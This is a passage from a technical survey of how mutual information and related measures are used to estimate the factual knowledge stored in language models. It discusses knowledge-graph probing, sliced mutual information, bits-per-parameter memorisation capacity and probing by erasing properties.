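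A comparison on FIGER supports their case. They also trained versions of both models on only the facts not counted as integrated, and report that these did much worse than the versions trained on the selected facts. For K-Adapter, the chosen tenth of the corpus was therefore more useful than the other nine tenths. This result can't be explained by the amount of text, or by the corpus having made no difference. A run on a random tenth would have been a valuable addition, as would repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

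In a related test, Hou and colleagues removed examples from the OpenEntity test set without changing the models. Removing the examples about entities that ERNIE had supposedly integrated left 27% of the set and lowered ERNIE's F1 by 22.67 points. Removing the examples about the other entities raised it by 1.57 points. For K-Adapter, the changes were only −0.35 and +0.47 points. ERNIE's large drop is suggestive, but the remaining examples may simply be harder, so the drop needs to be compared with plain BERT's on the same examples.

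These experimental results don't depend on the theorem or on MI. If the contrast on FIGER holds up, the attention weights can be used to pick out training data that helps with entity typing. That wouldn't show that a weight above 0.1 means the model knows the fact, or that the share of integrated triples corresponds to any number of bits. No later study appears to have applied GCS to other models, so its findings on dates and popular entities haven't been independently confirmed.

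### Mutual information on general language tasks

A year earlier, in a study of natural language understanding (NLU) titled *Does Knowledge Help General NLU?*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2021) had also used MI to compare models with and without added knowledge. They either appended dictionary definitions to the input text or added entity vectors to the word vectors. They report an average gain of 0.46 points across eight models and ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or tagging parts of speech.

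Xu and colleagues measured MI for one model, RoBERTa-base, on one task, deciding whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The model's score had risen most on this task, from 60.07 to as much as 62.89. At every layer, they estimated the MI between the activations and the input text, and between the activations and the correct label. Appending definitions raised both estimates. The researchers interpret this as the model keeping more of the input while discarding what is irrelevant to the task.

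Neither estimate supports that interpretation. The first is based on how well an added network could recover masked words, so it can rise when the words become easier to recover, even if no information was missing before. The second is the accuracy of an added classifier on test data, which isn't measured in bits, and a vector can reveal more about the label without losing anything else. The comparison also involves no external structure such as a knowledge graph, so it measures whether added definitions help with a task, not which facts a model has stored.

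## Measurements in large language models that complete knowledge graphs

Later studies use models with about 7 billion weights, more than 15 times as many as K-Adapter. These models perform knowledge-graph completion, which means finding true facts that a graph lacks. The simplest form of the task is triple classification, in which the model judges whether a triple such as (Lyon, country, France) is true.

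### A label instead of a graph

In these studies, each vector represents a whole triple, and the second variable is the triple's label, true or false, rather than an entity's local graph. True triples come from the knowledge graph, and researchers make false ones by replacing an entity in a true triple with another entity. They use equal numbers of each, so the label has 1 bit of entropy, and its mutual information with the vector cannot exceed 1 bit, however large the graph is. By comparison, identifying one of the 40,943 entities in WN18RR, a graph of English word senses, takes up to 15.3 bits.

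With two equally likely labels, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on MI of 1 − H_b(a) bits, where a is a classifier's accuracy and H_b is again the entropy of a biased coin. An accuracy of 85% implies at least 0.39 bits, and 95% implies at least 0.71.

As with local graphs, any model that gives every triple its own vector has the maximum MI, here 1 bit, even with random weights. The task's difficulty depends on how researchers make the false triples. Replacing France at random in (Lyon, country, France) might produce (Lyon, country, trombone), which one can reject without knowing where Lyon is.

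### Averaging over random lines

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, proposed a measure that avoids estimating MI between long vectors. One projects the vectors onto a random line, so that each becomes a single number, estimates the MI from these numbers, and averages the result over many lines. The original definition projects both variables. A label is already a single number, so for triples the definition becomes

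SI(X;Y) = average over θ of I(θ·X; Y)

Here X is the vector, Y is the label, θ is a direction drawn uniformly at random, and θ·X is the position of the vector along that direction.

Estimating mutual information along random lines requires fewer samples. For standard estimators in d dimensions, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) with n samples. At that rate, halving the error for vectors of 4,096 numbers would take 2^4,096 times as many samples. On a line, the error shrinks at roughly 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Using only m random lines adds an error that shrinks as 1/√m.

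Sliced MI is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it never exceeds MI. But Goldfeld and Greenewald warn against substituting it for MI, because the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

### Reading labels from a frozen model

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used sliced MI to explain how a language model can complete knowledge graphs without fine-tuning. They kept LLaMA-7B's weights frozen and gave it a prompt asking whether a triple is true. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict the label from the vector of the prompt's last token at a middle layer, instead of using LLaMA's answer. The training set had 3,000 triples, or 10,000 for UMLS, a graph of medical concepts.

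Another version of the prompt included a description of each entity before the question. GPT-3.5 wrote these descriptions from the triples around the entity in the graph. The table gives accuracies in per cent. FB13 and FB15K-237N are parts of Freebase, a database of general facts, and WN11 and WN18RR are parts of WordNet, a database of word senses.

| Method | FB13 | WN11 | FB15K-237N | WN18RR | UMLS |
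|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's written answer | 69.9 | 66.1 | 57.3 | 45.8 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on the same number of triples | 72.7 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 57.4 | 83.4 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on all training triples | 89.2 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 92.1 | 85.8 |
| Classifier on frozen vectors, names only | 85.5 | 87.2 | 67.4 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Classifier on frozen vectors, with descriptions | 91.2 | 91.7 | 72.6 | 92.4 | 86.0 |

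Xue and colleagues report an average relative gain of 47% over methods without fine-tuning. Much of this comes from WN18RR, where LLaMA's written answers were less accurate than random guessing and the classifier with descriptions doubled the accuracy. In the same comparison, the average gain on the other four graphs was 32%. LLaMA also wrote its answers without any training examples, so fine-tuning on the same number of triples is a fairer comparison. The classifier still did much better than fine-tuning on every graph except UMLS, where its lead was small.

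A longer version of the study, *Unlock the Power of Frozen LLMs*, gives the accuracy with descriptions for every second layer of LLaMA and of Mistral, another model of similar size. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and graph | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, FB13 | 66 | 80 | 91 | 88 | 84 |
| LLaMA, FB15K-237N | 53 | 57 | 72 | 69 | 66 |
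| LLaMA, WN18RR | 57 | 83 | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| Mistral, FB13 | 59 | 80 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| Mistral, FB15K-237N | 56 | 62 | 70 | 73 | 73 |
| Mistral, WN18RR | 64 | 86 | 92 | 91 | 92 |

In LLaMA, accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Xue and colleagues see a similar trend in Mistral, but on these three graphs its late layers do about as well as its middle ones. As with the token-recovery curve for OPT, the rise and fall probably reflect how easily a small classifier can extract the label, not a change in MI. The researchers chose layers by accuracy on validation triples and used sliced MI to compare prompts and fine-tuning, not to explain the layer curves.

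Estimates for each layer might not have explained much anyway. *TAPIOCA* (2026) uses estimates of the MI between each layer's vectors and the correct answer to examine why deleting certain layers can make a language model more accurate. Deleting the layers chosen by a pruning method raised the estimate at the following layer, which seemed to explain the improvement, but the method also deleted layers that had themselves raised the estimate.

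### Small values and their interpretation

For sliced MI, Xue and colleagues used the KSG estimator on each line, with three nearest neighbours:

| Model and prompt | WN18RR | FB13 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, names only | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Frozen, with descriptions | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned, names only | 0.023 | 0.037 |

Descriptions raised the value by an average of 34.1%, almost to the level of the fine-tuned model. The researchers infer that fine-tuning mainly aligns LLaMA's understanding of entities with the graph and adds little knowledge.

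Similar averages don't show that the frozen and fine-tuned models hold the same information or got it in the same way. A description of Lyon written from the graph may well mention France, so its prompt can give the frozen model facts that the fine-tuned model had to learn.

How the prompt presents the facts also affects accuracy. When Xue and colleagues listed the neighbouring triples without having GPT-3.5 rewrite them, accuracy averaged 6.2 points lower than with names alone. The longer prompt still contained the original triple, so the same information must have been harder for the classifier to extract.

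Sliced MI is also far below the MI implied by the classifier's accuracy. An accuracy of 92.4% on WN18RR guarantees at least 0.61 bits of MI, about 20 times the sliced value of 0.022 even if that value is in nats. The two measures also rank the graphs differently. Sliced MI is higher for FB13 with names alone (0.026) than for WN18RR with descriptions (0.022), but the classifier's accuracy is lower (85.5% versus 92.4%).

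High accuracy on one graph may also reflect how that graph's false triples look. A classifier trained on WN18RR was right 94% of the time on that graph but only 59% on FB13 and 55% on FB15K-237N, so it had evidently learned something much narrower than how to tell true statements from false ones. A classifier trained on FB13 transferred better, reaching 79% on WN18RR.

### Dilution and redundancy

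On a fixed list of triples, exact sliced MI has the same problem as MI. Projection onto a random line almost never maps two different vectors to the same point, so a triple's position on the line still determines its label, and exact sliced MI is 1 bit. The published values are much lower because the KSG estimator detects a relation only if triples with the same label tend to be neighbours on the line.

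An artificial example shows how weak that tendency can be. Suppose true and false triples form two clouds in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 units apart along one axis. A classifier that uses this axis is right 97.7% of the time, and the vectors carry 0.91 bits about the label. But a random line is nearly perpendicular to the axis, so the clouds almost coincide when projected onto it. Even with unlimited triples, the sliced MI is only about 0.0007 bits.

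Changes that add no information can raise this value. Halving the width of both clouds in the other 4,095 directions roughly quadruples it, although the MI and the best possible accuracy stay the same. Goldfeld and Greenewald give a similar example in two dimensions and see the effect as an advantage, because sliced MI rises when processing suppresses irrelevant features. Replacing 40 of the uninformative coordinates with copies of the informative one raises sliced MI nearly fortyfold, to about 0.03 bits. An increase from 0.016 to 0.022 could therefore come from rescaling or from duplicated coordinates.

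Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, made redundancy their main objection. In one experiment, they started with five nearly identical numbers and rescaled them in two ways before adding noise. The first kept them nearly identical, while the second removed the correlations between them. For Gaussian data, the results in nats were:

| Rescaling | MI between clean and noisy numbers | Sliced MI |
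|---|---|---|
| Numbers stay nearly identical | 3.04 | 1.83 |
| Numbers become uncorrelated | 7.49 | 0.14 |

Uncorrelated numbers transmit more than twice as much information through the noise as the near copies do, yet sliced MI is 13 times higher for the near copies. Semenenko and colleagues also studied two Gaussian vectors of length d whose matching coordinates are correlated. As the correlation approaches 1, MI grows without limit, but sliced MI never exceeds 3/(d − 1) nats. Because this bound shrinks as d grows, it is risky to compare sliced MI between layers or models whose vectors differ in length.

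Their examples project both variables, usually onto largely unrelated lines. This mismatch disappears when the second variable is a label. The example of the two clouds, where only the vectors are projected, shows that dilution and the preference for redundancy remain.

A simpler measure than mutual information may work as well. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict early in training which examples a model would later memorise. They tested three models, each with 7 billion weights, using a version of sliced MI that scores each example separately. This measure worked well with a fixed threshold of zero, which is convenient, but the ordinary classification loss could do better when they tuned its threshold.

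### Directions from a trained classifier

*RADAR*, which shares some authors with *FLAME*, tries to solve dilution. It fine-tunes LLaMA to pick the correct entities from four candidates, first by imitating written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on questions the model still got wrong. As in *FLAME*, a two-layer classifier then predicts the label from a middle layer.

To measure information, they replaced the random lines with directions from this classifier. Each unit i in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, adds a constant and applies an activation function called PReLU. KSG estimates the MI between the unit's output v_i and the label, and the final measure is the average over all n units:

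I_task = (1/n) Σ I(v_i;Y)

On WN18RR, this average was 62.9% higher for the new model than for LLaMA fine-tuned on triples written out as text. The accuracies, in per cent, also rose:

| Fine-tuning and method of answering | WN18RR | FB15K-237N | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples as text, written answer | 92.1 | 74.8 | 85.8 |
| Triples as text, classifier | 92.5 | 75.3 | 86.1 |
| Choice among candidates, classifier | 94.5 | 79.3 | 89.8 |
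| Choice and reinforcement learning, classifier | 95.3 | 81.6 | 91.7 |

One of the researchers' two reasons for using learned directions is that choosing lines at random gives every direction equal weight, although the relevant information often lies in a few. The example of the clouds shows that this is right, since the best line carries 0.91 bits and a random line carries almost none.

Their second reason, that PReLU captures nonlinear interactions between features, doesn't hold for this measure. PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned constant. If that constant is positive, the function is injective, so the unit's output has the same MI with the label as the weighted sum. The measure also doesn't capture interactions between units, because it is computed for one unit at a time.

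Training optimises learned directions to predict the labels, so a more accurate classifier will usually have more informative units, and the measure partly duplicates the classifier's accuracy. Memorisation would also inflate any estimate made on the training triples.

Goldfeld and Greenewald had shown how to check for overfitting. They took pairs of handwritten digits, either two zeros or two ones, so that the images in a pair shared at most 1 bit of information. The estimated sliced MI was 0.075 bits with a random projection to ten numbers per image and 0.680 bits with a learned projection. When they learned a projection for independently paired images, whose true MI is 0, the estimate was 0.029 bits, so overfitting explained little of the increase. *RADAR* doesn't describe a similar test with shuffled labels or a comparison with ordinary sliced MI.

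The average also depends on how information is distributed across the classifier's units. If all 100 units of a layer copy one informative direction, the measure equals the MI along that direction. If only one unit copies it and the other 99 are uninformative, the measure is a hundredth of that, though the classifier could be equally accurate. Since each language model gets its own classifier, a difference in the measure between two models may come from the classifiers.

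The 62.9% rise describes the average unit, not the total information about the label. On WN18RR, the classifier for the model fine-tuned on text was right 92.5% of the time, which guarantees that the vectors carry at least 0.62 bits about the label. The label has only 1 bit, so the exact MI could rise by at most about 62%, and only if the old vectors carried just this minimum and the new ones carried the full bit. The guaranteed minimum rises by 18%, to 0.73 bits.

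*RADAR* also tests more directly whether the model learned relations it can apply elsewhere. When the researchers withheld 40% of the entities from training, accuracy on triples with unseen entities fell sharply for the model fine-tuned on text, but much less for the new model. Training on UMLS also raised scores by an average of 11.6 points on five medical and science subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU questions have four options, like the training questions, so some of that gain may come from practice with the format. The test on unseen entities is better evidence of generalisation, and it doesn't require an estimate of MI.

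## Experiments with synthetic facts of known information content

An untrained network's representations can still have high mutual information with external structure, because even random weights preserve information about the input. Some researchers therefore measure the mutual information between a network's weights and the facts in its training data. They generate these facts at random before training, so they know the exact entropy. An untrained network scores zero on this measure because its weights are independent of the facts.

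### Bits in the weights

Suppose a separate toss of a fair coin puts each of the four cities in either France or Italy. There are 16 equally likely outcomes, so the facts Z have 4 bits of entropy. A network then trains on the actual outcome and ends up with weights θ. The mutual information is

I(Z;θ) = H(Z) − H(Z|θ)

If someone can recover all four answers from the weights, H(Z|θ) is 0 and the weights share 4 bits with the facts. If the weights determine three of the answers but contain no information about the fourth, they share 3 bits.

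The earlier measurements kept the graph fixed, but these experiments assign each city's country by coin flip. An untrained network's vector for Lyon still identifies Lyon, but it doesn't depend on which country Lyon was assigned.

The MI can't exceed the entropy of the weights, so a network with P weights of 16 bits each shares at most 16P bits with the facts. For a lower bound, one asks the network for every answer. If L is the total loss, meaning the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gives to the right answers, then on average over the possible outcomes

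I(Z;θ) ≥ H(Z) − L

This bound is the classifier bound with the weights replacing the vector, and the network itself is the probe. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct country, the loss is 0.6 bits and the bound is 3.4 bits.

A network that names the wrong country every time can still have all 4 bits of MI with the facts, like the earlier model that swapped France and Italy, but its bound is negative. Only correct answers raise the bound, so it measures knowledge better here than the MI it estimates. The bound also excludes facts that a model encodes but doesn't output.

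### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, or 16 bits, and 263 possible employers, or 8 bits. A person's attributes total 47.6 bits. The model must also learn which of 160 million possible names occur, and this adds about 7 bits per person if there are a million people.

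They calculate the stored information as

stored bits = N (log₂ N₀ − L_name + log₂ S₀ − L_value)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. L_name and L_value are the average losses, in bits, on a person's name and attributes. Even a perfect model has an L_name of log₂ N, since it can't predict which of the N people a biography will describe. The calculation ignores the loss on stock phrases such as "was employed in", which contain no facts.

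A counting argument supports the formula. Suppose there are N facts, each with T possible values. A model that can be trained to recall any such list perfectly needs a different setting of its weights for each of the T^N possible lists, so the weights must hold at least N log₂ T bits. Allen-Zhu and Li extend this to models that make errors. The facts have to be random, because a designer could build one fixed list into the architecture and store it without trainable weights.

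The experiments used versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Two other architectures, LLaMA and Mistral, came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did.

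Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, while rounding them to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold 2 bits of facts, so the loss came from how the rounding changed the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that quantising during training might avoid it.

The composition of the training data mattered even more. When seven eighths of the text described people who almost never reappeared, models stored about 20 times less about the remaining people after 100 exposures. With a special token at the start of each useful biography, they stored only about 2 times less.

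### Random strings and compression

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of natural language. Each string has 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore has 11 bits of entropy and a string has 704, and knowing one string does not help predict another.

In "How much do language models memorize?", Morris et al. (2025) begin with the mutual information between data and weights. They object that an experiment has only one dataset and one trained model, which have no entropy by themselves. They therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This length can't be computed in general, so they approximate it by compression. If a model gives a string the probability p, arithmetic coding can store the string in about −log₂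 p bits. The amount memorised is the number of bits saved by using the model, so a string that takes 704 bits without the model and 100 with it counts as 604 memorised bits.

"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) describes training GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and the paper takes its maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. The paper's headline figure of 3.6 comes from a line fitted to the same kind of data. Training at 32-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83, although it doubled the size of each weight.

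Memorisation is harder to measure in real text because a model can also save bits by knowing the language. An artificial language makes it possible to separate the two sources of savings exactly. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses one in which a sequence of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60 takes 35.4 bits to encode before any learning. A model that has learned all the rules of the language, but nothing about particular sequences, encodes it in 20.9 bits. Generalisation can therefore save up to 14.5 bits, so a model that encodes a training sequence in 5 bits must also have memorised about 16 bits of it.

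Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so Morris and colleagues use a reference model trained on more data. If it gives a passage the probability q, the amount memorised is

log₂ max(p, q) − log₂ q

Measured memorisation of a passage is zero unless the trained model predicts the passage better than the reference model does. On web text, memorisation grew with the training set until the models reached their capacity, then fell as they became better at predicting new text. The most memorised passages contained rare words, usually in languages other than English, and one model could reproduce a Japanese passage from a single token. With large training sets, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so reproducing a passage doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

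### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their 2-bit figure from the loss and tested quantisation separately, although Morris and colleagues describe the figure as obtained "via quantization". Both teams therefore measured how well a model predicts its data.

The string and biography experiments trained for very different lengths of time. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. A model with 6.86 million parameters, given the roughly 36,000 strings needed to fill it, would train on each string about 57,000 times. Each biography was shown 1,000 times. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the string test by fine-tuning all the weights of a small pretrained model. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

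But training time can't explain the whole gap. The sizes of Tan and colleagues' datasets imply that the model had seen each string at most a few hundred times when it reached 3.04 bits. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random triples, with one token for each entity and no sentences, and searched for the smallest network that could recall every fact. Even with up to 40,000 exposures, the larger datasets gave only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

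Handling English sentences can't be the main reason for the lower figure either, since these triples contained none. Requiring perfect recall could have lowered the result, because it excludes larger datasets that a network stores only partly. But Allen-Zhu and Li counted partial knowledge and still found no model above 2.3 bits per parameter. Facts may take more parameters per bit than strings, but none of these studies trained the same network on both, so the cause remains unclear.

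Other experiments gave lower values. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences. Some sequences appeared in training far more often than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times for the 12-layer models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a random-label test modelled on Morris and colleagues' method and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter.

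| Study | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Triples | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04–2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | Strings | 1,000,000 steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Strings | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
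| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary sequences | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | 0.5–1 |

There is therefore no universal number of bits per parameter, but within one set-up the results are consistent enough to compare networks, and a positive score is evidence of learning. Tan and colleagues checked this with 1,024 strings the model had never seen and measured less than 0.25 memorised bits per string. With random facts, a model also can't use shortcuts such as guessing a city's country from the spelling of its name. Measurements on activations need separate controls for positive scores without learning and for such shortcuts.

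### Where the network stores a fact

The total number of bits in a set of facts can rule out some places where a network might store them, though it can't identify which weights hold a particular fact. Basareh and colleagues argue that a transformer's capacity grows exponentially with its width, not in proportion to its parameters. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts with about 700,000 bits of entropy. The smallest network that learned them had only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. That would be 152 bits per weight, but a 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 bits, so most of the information must be in the embedding table. The table had 99% of the parameters and grew with the number of entities. When it is included, the exponential growth disappears and the figure settles near 2 bits per parameter.

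Researchers have to change the network to locate facts more precisely. Many believe that transformers store facts mainly in their MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer before training, and the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, though after only 100 exposures these models stored less than two-thirds as many bits per parameter as complete ones.

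Tan and colleagues froze a network and trained small adapters of about equal size. Adapters on MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those on attention layers stored 2.03. Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer network on one set of sequences and then on another, until it had forgotten the first. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, the network again predicted the first set better than chance. These results apply to whole types of layer and do not show where a single fact is stored.

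### Whether the network can use a fact

A model can store a fact without being able to use it to answer questions. In one version of the biographies, each person had a single fixed text. Models trained on this version stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that almost none of this kind of knowledge is extractable. They test extraction by fine-tuning a model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then asking about the other half. Models trained on biographies with varied wording mostly passed this test, although those at the limit of their capacity answered fewer questions than their recall of the biographies would suggest, by a factor of about 1.2.

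Another limitation of the biographies is that only the city where a person works can be inferred from other facts about them. Basareh and colleagues also tested triples in which some facts follow from others. For example, if a is the mother of b and b is a parent of c, then a is the grandmother of c. Networks needed less width for such data than for the same number of unrelated facts, so they apparently used the rule instead of storing every triple separately. This advantage appeared only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the search covered only learning rate and batch size, rule-based facts needed as much width as unrelated ones.

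### Real facts

Nobody can list all the ways real facts depend on each other, so their joint entropy is unknown. If Paris and Lyon were always in the same country, the four cities would have 3 bits of entropy instead of 4, and counting one bit per city would overestimate what a model had stored.

Estimates of the model size needed to store real collections of facts differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They put the length of these texts at 20.5 billion words, so their belief holds only if the texts contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they did not measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters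 with 100 passes over the data. The two estimates concern different collections and very different amounts of training.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reverses this approach, estimating a closed model's parameter count from its factual knowledge. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two. Facts that the model rarely saw in training would add uncertainty, since models store 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

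Using a reference model avoids the need for a known entropy, but it changes what is measured. Morris and colleagues' reference models trained on text that included the smaller models' training data. If both models have learned that Lyon is in France, the smaller model predicts a sentence stating this no better than the reference model does. The method then counts 0 memorised bits and classes the fact as generalisation, even though a study of factual knowledge is meant to detect that the model knows it.

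Researchers can also plant random facts among ordinary training data. Tan and colleagues hid random numbers in the answers to some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the answers directly, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit numbers and 60% of the bits in eight-digit numbers. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on rewards for the model's own outputs, stored none, because the model almost never produced the right number by chance. The entropy of the planted facts is known exactly even when the rest of the data is real, but the method measures only how well a model learns random additions, not how much knowledge about the world it encodes.

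## Interventions that test whether the model uses the information

A probe or a critic reads a network's vectors from outside. However high its estimate, the network itself may ignore what the probe found. The estimate therefore bears on the first of Harding's conditions, that the vectors carry the information, but not on the second, that the model uses it. Flint's requirement that information be accessible raises a similar problem. To test for use, researchers alter the vectors and see how the output changes. (The retraining test of the Graph Convolution Simulator altered the training data instead, so it couldn't show which encoded facts a model relies on.)

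### Properties that the task never required

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed the networks for that property. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 out of 392,702. They made one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

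The table gives probe accuracies (%) for one of their networks, a BiLSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property useless | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
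| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could recover it. The starting word vectors mattered much more. Much of what the probe found evidently came from the earlier training that produced those vectors, rather than from the task the researchers meant to study.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter, so it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. When they gave the network shorter vectors, the probe did worse but accuracy on the task stayed the same, so a network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need. This fits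 the proofs of injectivity, since a network that preserves its input also preserves the irrelevant parts.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing it from the vectors should make the model worse at its task. They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, finds the directions in the vector space that the classifier relies on, and sets every vector's component along those directions to zero. It then trains a new classifier on the modified vectors and repeats the process until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

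They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before erasure it was right about 94% of the time, because the word it had to predict was included in its input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after erasing as many random directions |
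|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance for the task. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy, calculated from the table, is −0.09, and they report a p-value of 0.87.

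Six properties are too few to rule out a relation between a probe's accuracy and how much word prediction suffers when the property is erased, and the result depends on how the probes are scored. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but it beats guessing by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the same losses. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion. A linear probe beats guessing by about 25 points on them, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. BERT's last layer therefore encodes phrase boundaries that its output layer doesn't need.

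Erasing information about phrase ends had a small effect, rather than none, when the researchers hid each word from the model, as in BERT's training. It lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, whereas erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

### Damage to other features

Erasing hundreds of directions from a vector could harm a model whatever those directions encode, so the table includes random directions as a control. For the 12 parts of speech, erasing random directions lowered accuracy by 4 points and erasing the property lowered it by 32, so most of the loss came from the particular directions erased. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, because BERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions and erasing any 738 of them ruins word prediction. With hidden words, the procedure called for 820 directions, more than the vectors have, and accuracy fell to 4.7% for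 both the property and the random control.

The random control matches the number of directions erased but not how much the vectors vary along them. If the vectors vary more along the directions that a classifier picks, erasing those directions changes the vectors more than erasing random ones does, even if the model doesn't use the property. A stricter control would match the size of the change.

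The erased directions may also contain features that only correlate with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and trained a new output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information. Full recovery doesn't prove that only the property was erased, because the new output layer may have learned to compensate for other lost information.

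The pattern of errors is stronger evidence, because general damage to the model would probably not produce it. After the researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT's representations of masked words, its accuracy in predicting those words fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger classed as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982.

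### What erasure leaves behind

Erasure of this kind removes linearly usable information and may leave the mutual information (MI) unchanged. For example, a model could place the four cities as follows:

| City | Country | Vector | After erasing the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Lyon | France | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Rome | Italy | (0.9, −1) | 0.9 |
| Milan | Italy | (−0.9, −1) | −0.9 |

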